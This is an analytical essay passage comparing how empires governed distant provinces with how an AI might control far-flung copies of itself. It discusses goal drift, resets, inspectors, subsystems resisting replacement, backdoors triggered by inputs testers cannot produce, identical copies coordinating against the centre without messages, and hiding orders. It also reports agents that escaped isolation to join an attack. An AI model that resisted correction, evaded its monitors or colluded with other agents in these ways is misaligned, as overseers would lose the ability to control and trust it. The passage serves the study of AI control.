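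The centre could also create conflict by how it divided the work, as empires did when they made an officer responsible for a single border. A subsystem that the centre judged only by the safety of one region would ask for more than its share of resources. Delay makes this mistake tempting, because the centre can judge a narrow task from far away more easily than a contribution to the whole.

Delay does give the distant part better local information than the centre has. *From territorial scale to distributed agency*, an essay on AI in space settlements, notes that a signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and that a spacecraft behind the Moon loses contact without a relay. Engineers therefore have to leave real-time decisions to the AI on board. But a governor's knowledge was a problem for his ruler only because the two wanted different things. If *b* is zero in the garrison model,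 the ruler should let the governor decide whenever there is any delay, and the governor has no reason to exaggerate in his reports. A loyal subsystem could make every local decision itself without any loss to the centre.

Loyal parts could still get in each other's way. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a question first posted on a forum about invented worlds, warns that copies with exactly the same goals would make judgments based on different observations. Suppose two stations ten light-minutes apart share one reserve of repair robots, and both have an emergency. Each calls for the robots, and neither can learn of the other's call for ten minutes. Both have acted correctly on what they knew, but one is counting on help that will not come. The stations could avoid the worst of this by agreeing in advance that the robots will go to the larger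 emergency and that neither station will rely on them until they confirm they are coming.

### Force, inspection and punishment

An Lushan had an army because his emperor gave him one, while the Spanish crown kept its viceroys short of soldiers. The centre of an AI could also choose how well to equip its distant parts. Distance would limit that choice, as it did for empires, because a station light-years from help would need its own power supply and the means to repair itself, and perhaps to defend itself.

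A separated part of an AI would not necessarily need the ability to copy itself, which could be more dangerous than weapons. A rebel governor had to recruit from people who already lived in his province, but if a rogue machine near the closest star could double its numbers every year, it could become about 360 machines in the 8.5 years before the centre's first order to stop arrived. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why we see no signs of other civilisations, argues that a cautious civilisation could forbid open-ended copying and still send out probes that copy themselves a limited number of times or not at all. A probe that lacks the machinery to build another one cannot break such a rule whatever its goals become, whereas the centre has to rely on the loyalty of a probe that is only instructed not to copy itself.

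Spanish inspectors had to cross an ocean, but an AI's centre could send an inspector with the subsystem from the start, one that shared the centre's goals and had no local business partners. This inspector might also be able to read the subsystem's internal workings, which no Spanish inspector could do with a viceroy. Its reports would still reach the centre late, so the inspector would need the power to stop the subsystem without asking first. The centre would then depend on the inspector's loyalty, as the crown depended on the judges who deposed Núñez Vela.

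Punishment works only on an agent that values what the centre can take away. An AI that did not age might care about a penalty far in the future almost as much as an immediate one, so delay would hardly weaken the threat. However, a subsystem that cares only about building telescopes loses nothing if the centre replaces it with another that builds them equally well. The threat of replacement would not deter it, but it would also have no reason to resist being replaced.

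A subsystem whose goals have drifted would have a reason to prevent its own replacement, because it would expect the new subsystem to pursue the old goals. Loyal subsystems would lack this reason, so a centre that tested its power to replace subsystems only on loyal ones would learn little about whether it could remove a disloyal one.

### How copies might keep the same goals

The case for loyalty in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and have learned to give it the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by such systems could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

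Philip II's officials in Manila had only his letters to consult. People who consult a written law have a similar problem, because they cannot ask it about cases its drafters never imagined. An institution could instead store a whole mind that understood the law's purpose and ask it. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to consulting the framers of the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret the text.

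Digital storage also makes exact copying possible. Suppose that each copy of one bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check, and that the system then restores whatever most of the copies show. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in two billion with eleven. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. A system can protect calculations in a similar way by breaking them into steps, running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. For a calculation of *w* operations, the number of machines needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of *w*, so even very long calculations remain practical.

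These methods would fail if an earthquake destroyed a whole data centre, because it would damage every copy there at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. It would also have to keep renewing them, because error correction cannot save a magnetic hard drive once the whole drive has lost its magnetism, as Finnveden conceded in a later discussion.

Even with perfect storage and working hardware, an AI's goals can change as it learns about the world, which it must do to be useful. If its values are spread through its habits of thought, as a person's seem to be, new experience might shift them. Or its values might depend on a concept, such as democracy, that it comes to understand differently as it learns more.

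Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways for an institution to limit this drift. For an important or unfamiliar decision, it could start up a stored original. The original would have had no experiences to change it and would need only the facts of the case. Whoever presented the facts could still influence the answer, so the institution would start several copies of the original, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and compare their answers. It could reset systems that do routine work to a tested state as often as it liked. Systems that do research need a longer memory, so copies that had seen less of the material would have to approve each result. To remove random drift, several systems with different backgrounds could vote.

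Resets have a cost, because the system loses what it has learned about local conditions. In the garrison model, a governor's aims drifted with a variance of *g* for each month in office. Suppose that each reset adds 8 units of squared error in total while the subsystem relearns its surroundings. With a reset every *N* months, the average monthly error from drift and relearning is

*gN*/2 + 8/*N*

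If *g* is 0.25, the best interval between resets is eight months and the average error is 2. Orders based on news sixteen months old would have an error of 16. If learning changed the subsystem's aims a hundred times more slowly, the subsystem could go 80 months between resets. Rulers had no way to reset a governor to the opinions he held when he left.

Drift can be hard to distinguish from learning. One proposed test is whether a less informed copy of the system, after hearing a fair summary, would reject what the more informed copy wants. Another is whether the conclusions depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. If the copies still could not agree, a very cautious institution could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future. It might even stop all philosophy that could change its values. That would make it very stable, but it could never find out that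 its original values were mistaken.

Delay weakens one part of this plan. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with complicated values would do best to have a single central interpreter that any system could ask when unsure what to do, but they add that this works only as far as the speed of light allows. A settlement several light-years away would need its own stored originals, and they accept that parts with separate values are more likely to diverge slightly, and perhaps to fight. They still think that settlements out of contact could stay true to the original and carry preserved rules for settling any differences if they met again.

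They are confident about storage and copying but less confident about goals, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. Alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and give at least 20% as a cautious figure. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, where a society could avoid drift by not changing at all. Distant settlements would have to deal with unfamiliar conditions, so we can infer little about them from that easier case. MacAskill's later Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists AGI-enforced institutions and the settlement of space among events that could have very lasting effects, though he is not very confident that they will occur.

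### A faithful copy of the wrong goal

Error correction would also preserve any mistake in the AI's goals. If the developers gave the centre goals that people would not want, its distant parts could be perfectly loyal and still do harm everywhere. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its developers intend. They expect that enough time and effort could solve the problem, at least for AI at about the human level.

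A goal that was right at first might also stop fitting the world. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fail in situations that the AI itself creates. For example, once millions of people write with the help of AI, whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question that values encoded earlier could not have addressed. The problem resembles the one behind "I obey but I do not comply".

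The objection is strong against a written list of rules but weaker against a stored mind, which could hear about the new situation and think about it. However, the more the world has changed, the more that mind has to learn before it can judge, and the more its values may change as it learns. A settlement could therefore rely on its stored original for longer if its surroundings changed slowly than if it was transforming itself.

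Suppose the centre learns something and changes its goals, while a distant subsystem keeps the original ones. The subsystem could refuse new orders and claim to be the loyal one, much as Gonzalo Pizarro marched against a viceroy under the king's banner. Delay could keep both sides from noticing the disagreement for years, so a designer would have to decide beforehand whether the parts owed their loyalty to the centre or to the stored original goals.

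### Small differences that spread

Distant parts of an AI would learn different things, and some might pass what they had learned to the copies they made. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that if AI agents can copy themselves and the copies vary, selection may favour whichever agents make the most copies, whatever their designers wanted. It compares the result to an intelligent, adaptive computer virus.

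Even a small difference could matter eventually. Suppose one settlement in a thousand is slightly keener to expand and founds 1% more settlements than the others in each generation. If its descendants inherit the difference, they will be the majority after about 700 generations. A governor's ambition did not spread like this, because his successor was usually a stranger sent from the capital.

Error correction would prevent random copying mistakes, which supply much of the variation in living things, but it would also preserve any difference a settlement had learned. Finnveden and colleagues expect this variation to be small and think supervisors would notice it. Starting every new settlement from the stored original, instead of from its parent, would be a better safeguard. The parent could still become more expansionist, but its descendants would not inherit the change, so it could not build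 up over generations. This works only if the parent uses the original, and because nobody from the centre can check, the parent settlement's own inspectors would have to.

### When every copy has the same flaw

Voting among copies can correct independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose five copies check a decision, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. The majority will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that the original had a flaw that makes every copy wrong, the total risk is about 2.1%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 2%.

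Testing might not reveal the flaw. Finnveden and colleagues describe a system that behaves badly only when it sees something the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number. These are extremely hard to find, but the system could check them immediately by multiplying them. The testers might have to examine the system's internal workings to discover what it would do, and nobody knows how well such methods will work on future AI. Checkers of a different design would be less likely to share the flaw, but also less certain to share the centre's goals.

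Governors at least differed from one another. In AD 69 Verginius refused the throne, while Vitellius accepted it. If every governor had been a copy of Vitellius, Rome could not have counted on a loyal one to oppose him.

Slow communication would also protect the centre less if the AI's parts were copies of each other. Governors had to exchange messages to plan a revolt, but two identical subsystems with the same evidence could reach the same conclusion without communicating, and each could predict that the other would. They would be less able to coordinate this way once they had learned different things, so resets that keep their goals alike would also preserve this danger.

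Fast messages can also help agents conspire, as telegrams helped the plotters in Manchuria. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and within days about 700 of them joined an attack that was outside their assigned tasks.

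### Forged and missing messages

An obedient subsystem would still have to know which orders came from the centre. The forum question *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion* raises this problem for wars and first contact with other species, when messages would matter most and an enemy would have the most reason to interfere with them.

Forgery is probably the easier part to prevent. The centre could sign each message with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and number its messages so that nobody could pass off an old one as new. But a valid signature proves only that the sender had the key, and a rival that had captured the centre might have it too. Similarly, the Spanish royal family really did abdicate in 1808, but Napoleon had forced them to.

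No code can get a message past an enemy who jams the signal. Suppose the centre sends a message every day and one in ten goes missing at random. The chance of losing six in a row is one in a million, so a subsystem that heard nothing for six days could be fairly sure that something was wrong. But it could not tell whether an enemy was jamming the signal, its own receiver had broken or the centre no longer existed.

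A designer could tell the subsystem to halt anything risky when messages stop arriving, but an enemy could then paralyse it by jamming, perhaps just before an attack. If the subsystem were allowed to act alone during a silence, an enemy could isolate it and provoke it into a mistake. A disloyal subsystem could also hide an order, as the viceroy Baños did, and claim that it had never arrived. An inspector with its own receiver would make this claim harder to sustain, and the designer could limit what the subsystem may do in a silence, for example by letting it defend itself but not expand. These precautions would be useful even if every part of the AI were loyal, because a loyal subsystem may not know what the centre would have ordered.

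### Control or cooperation

Adam Ford, who writes about the future of AI, suggests that a mind too large to stay unified could control its fragments, or the fragments could cooperate.

Control depends on the centre being able to keep its parts weak or have something trustworthy watch them on the spot. Keeping them weak may be difficult. The forum question suggests that a ruler could use agents less intelligent than itself, but that even an agent of human intelligence might be able to build its own superintelligence. It concludes that a rational ruler might refuse to expand beyond the region it could watch directly, and would stop anyone else from leaving.

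The argument is more convincing if one rogue settlement could destroy everything. If a ruler has a hundred settlements and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming a threat, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But 99 loyal settlements might be able to stop a single rogue, especially if it could not copy itself. If all the settlements shared one flaw, the chance of any trouble would be only 1%, but they would all turn against the centre together.

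Staying at home is also risky, since one disaster could destroy everything the ruler values. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that even a small probe could serve as a backup and an observatory, so sending one could be rational for a civilisation that cares about survival or knowledge. A ruler worried about disloyalty could therefore send probes with very little power instead of sending nothing. Spain governed Mexico in roughly this way while it kept few soldiers there.

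The fragments could cooperate even if they wanted different things, as long as the balance of power led each to expect more from peace than from attacking the others. They would also have to detect broken agreements. Delay would slow this down, but very patient fragments might not mind waiting years to retaliate. Distance would also give a defender time to prepare for a slow fleet, but not for a weapon travelling at nearly the speed of light, which would arrive just after the first sign of its launch.

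Agreements would be easier to keep if the fragments could bind themselves. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. A sultan and his governor had no such enforcer, and Muhammad Ali's settlement with Mahmud lasted only while both sides, and the European powers, found it acceptable. But each fragment would need to be sure that the enforcer had the agreed goals. If they could be sure of that, the centre could probably have built loyal parts to begin with.

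If *AGI and Lock-in* is right, an AI could split into separate parts without choosing between control and cooperation. Parts that kept the same goals, and did not care which of them achieved those goals, would have no conflict of interest to settle by force or bargaining. They would still need rules for settling honest disagreements about facts, like the one between the two stations that both called for the repair robots. A centre unsure of their loyalty might also want controls, but parts weak enough for it to control might be unable to protect themselves or anyone else if the centre failed.

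### Choosing the precedents

Writers often use the history of communication to predict how societies or AI systems will behave across space. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* begins with the runners who carried laws, warnings and news of the new moon in ancient Israel, then turns to how people could govern settlements beyond Earth. The comparison works well for information, because an old report is out of date whether a runner or a radio signal carried it, and whether a person or a machine reads it.

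Lessons about loyalty are harder to draw because history offers so many cases to choose from. The Praetorian Guard auctioned the Roman throne in AD 193, and the mamluks, who were slave soldiers, took over Egypt in 1250. Someone who expects AI to turn on its makers can cite these cases, while someone who expects loyalty can cite the Swiss Guards, hundreds of whom died defending the French king's palace in 1792. Adding more examples to either side would not show how often armed servants rebel. Estimating that would require choosing the cases before knowing how they ended, and including the garrisons that served quietly for decades and so received little attention from historians.

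Even a single case can be useful if it shows how a safeguard failed, as the Janissaries do. The Ottoman sultans tried to prevent them from having private interests. Officials took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and raised them as the sultan's slaves, with no relatives at court and at first no right to marry. This produced disciplined infantry for generations, but the rules later lapsed, and the Janissaries acquired wives, sons and businesses. They killed Sultan Osman II in 1622, two centuries before Mahmud II destroyed the corps.

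The history of the Janissaries supports the worry that an agent can acquire interests its makers tried to leave out. But the Janissaries acquired theirs through marriage and trade, so anyone who applies the case to AI has to explain what else could give an AI such interests. Learning might, or a goal that refers to the AI itself. Communication delay had little to do with the change in the Janissaries' interests, because many of them lived in the same city as the sultan.
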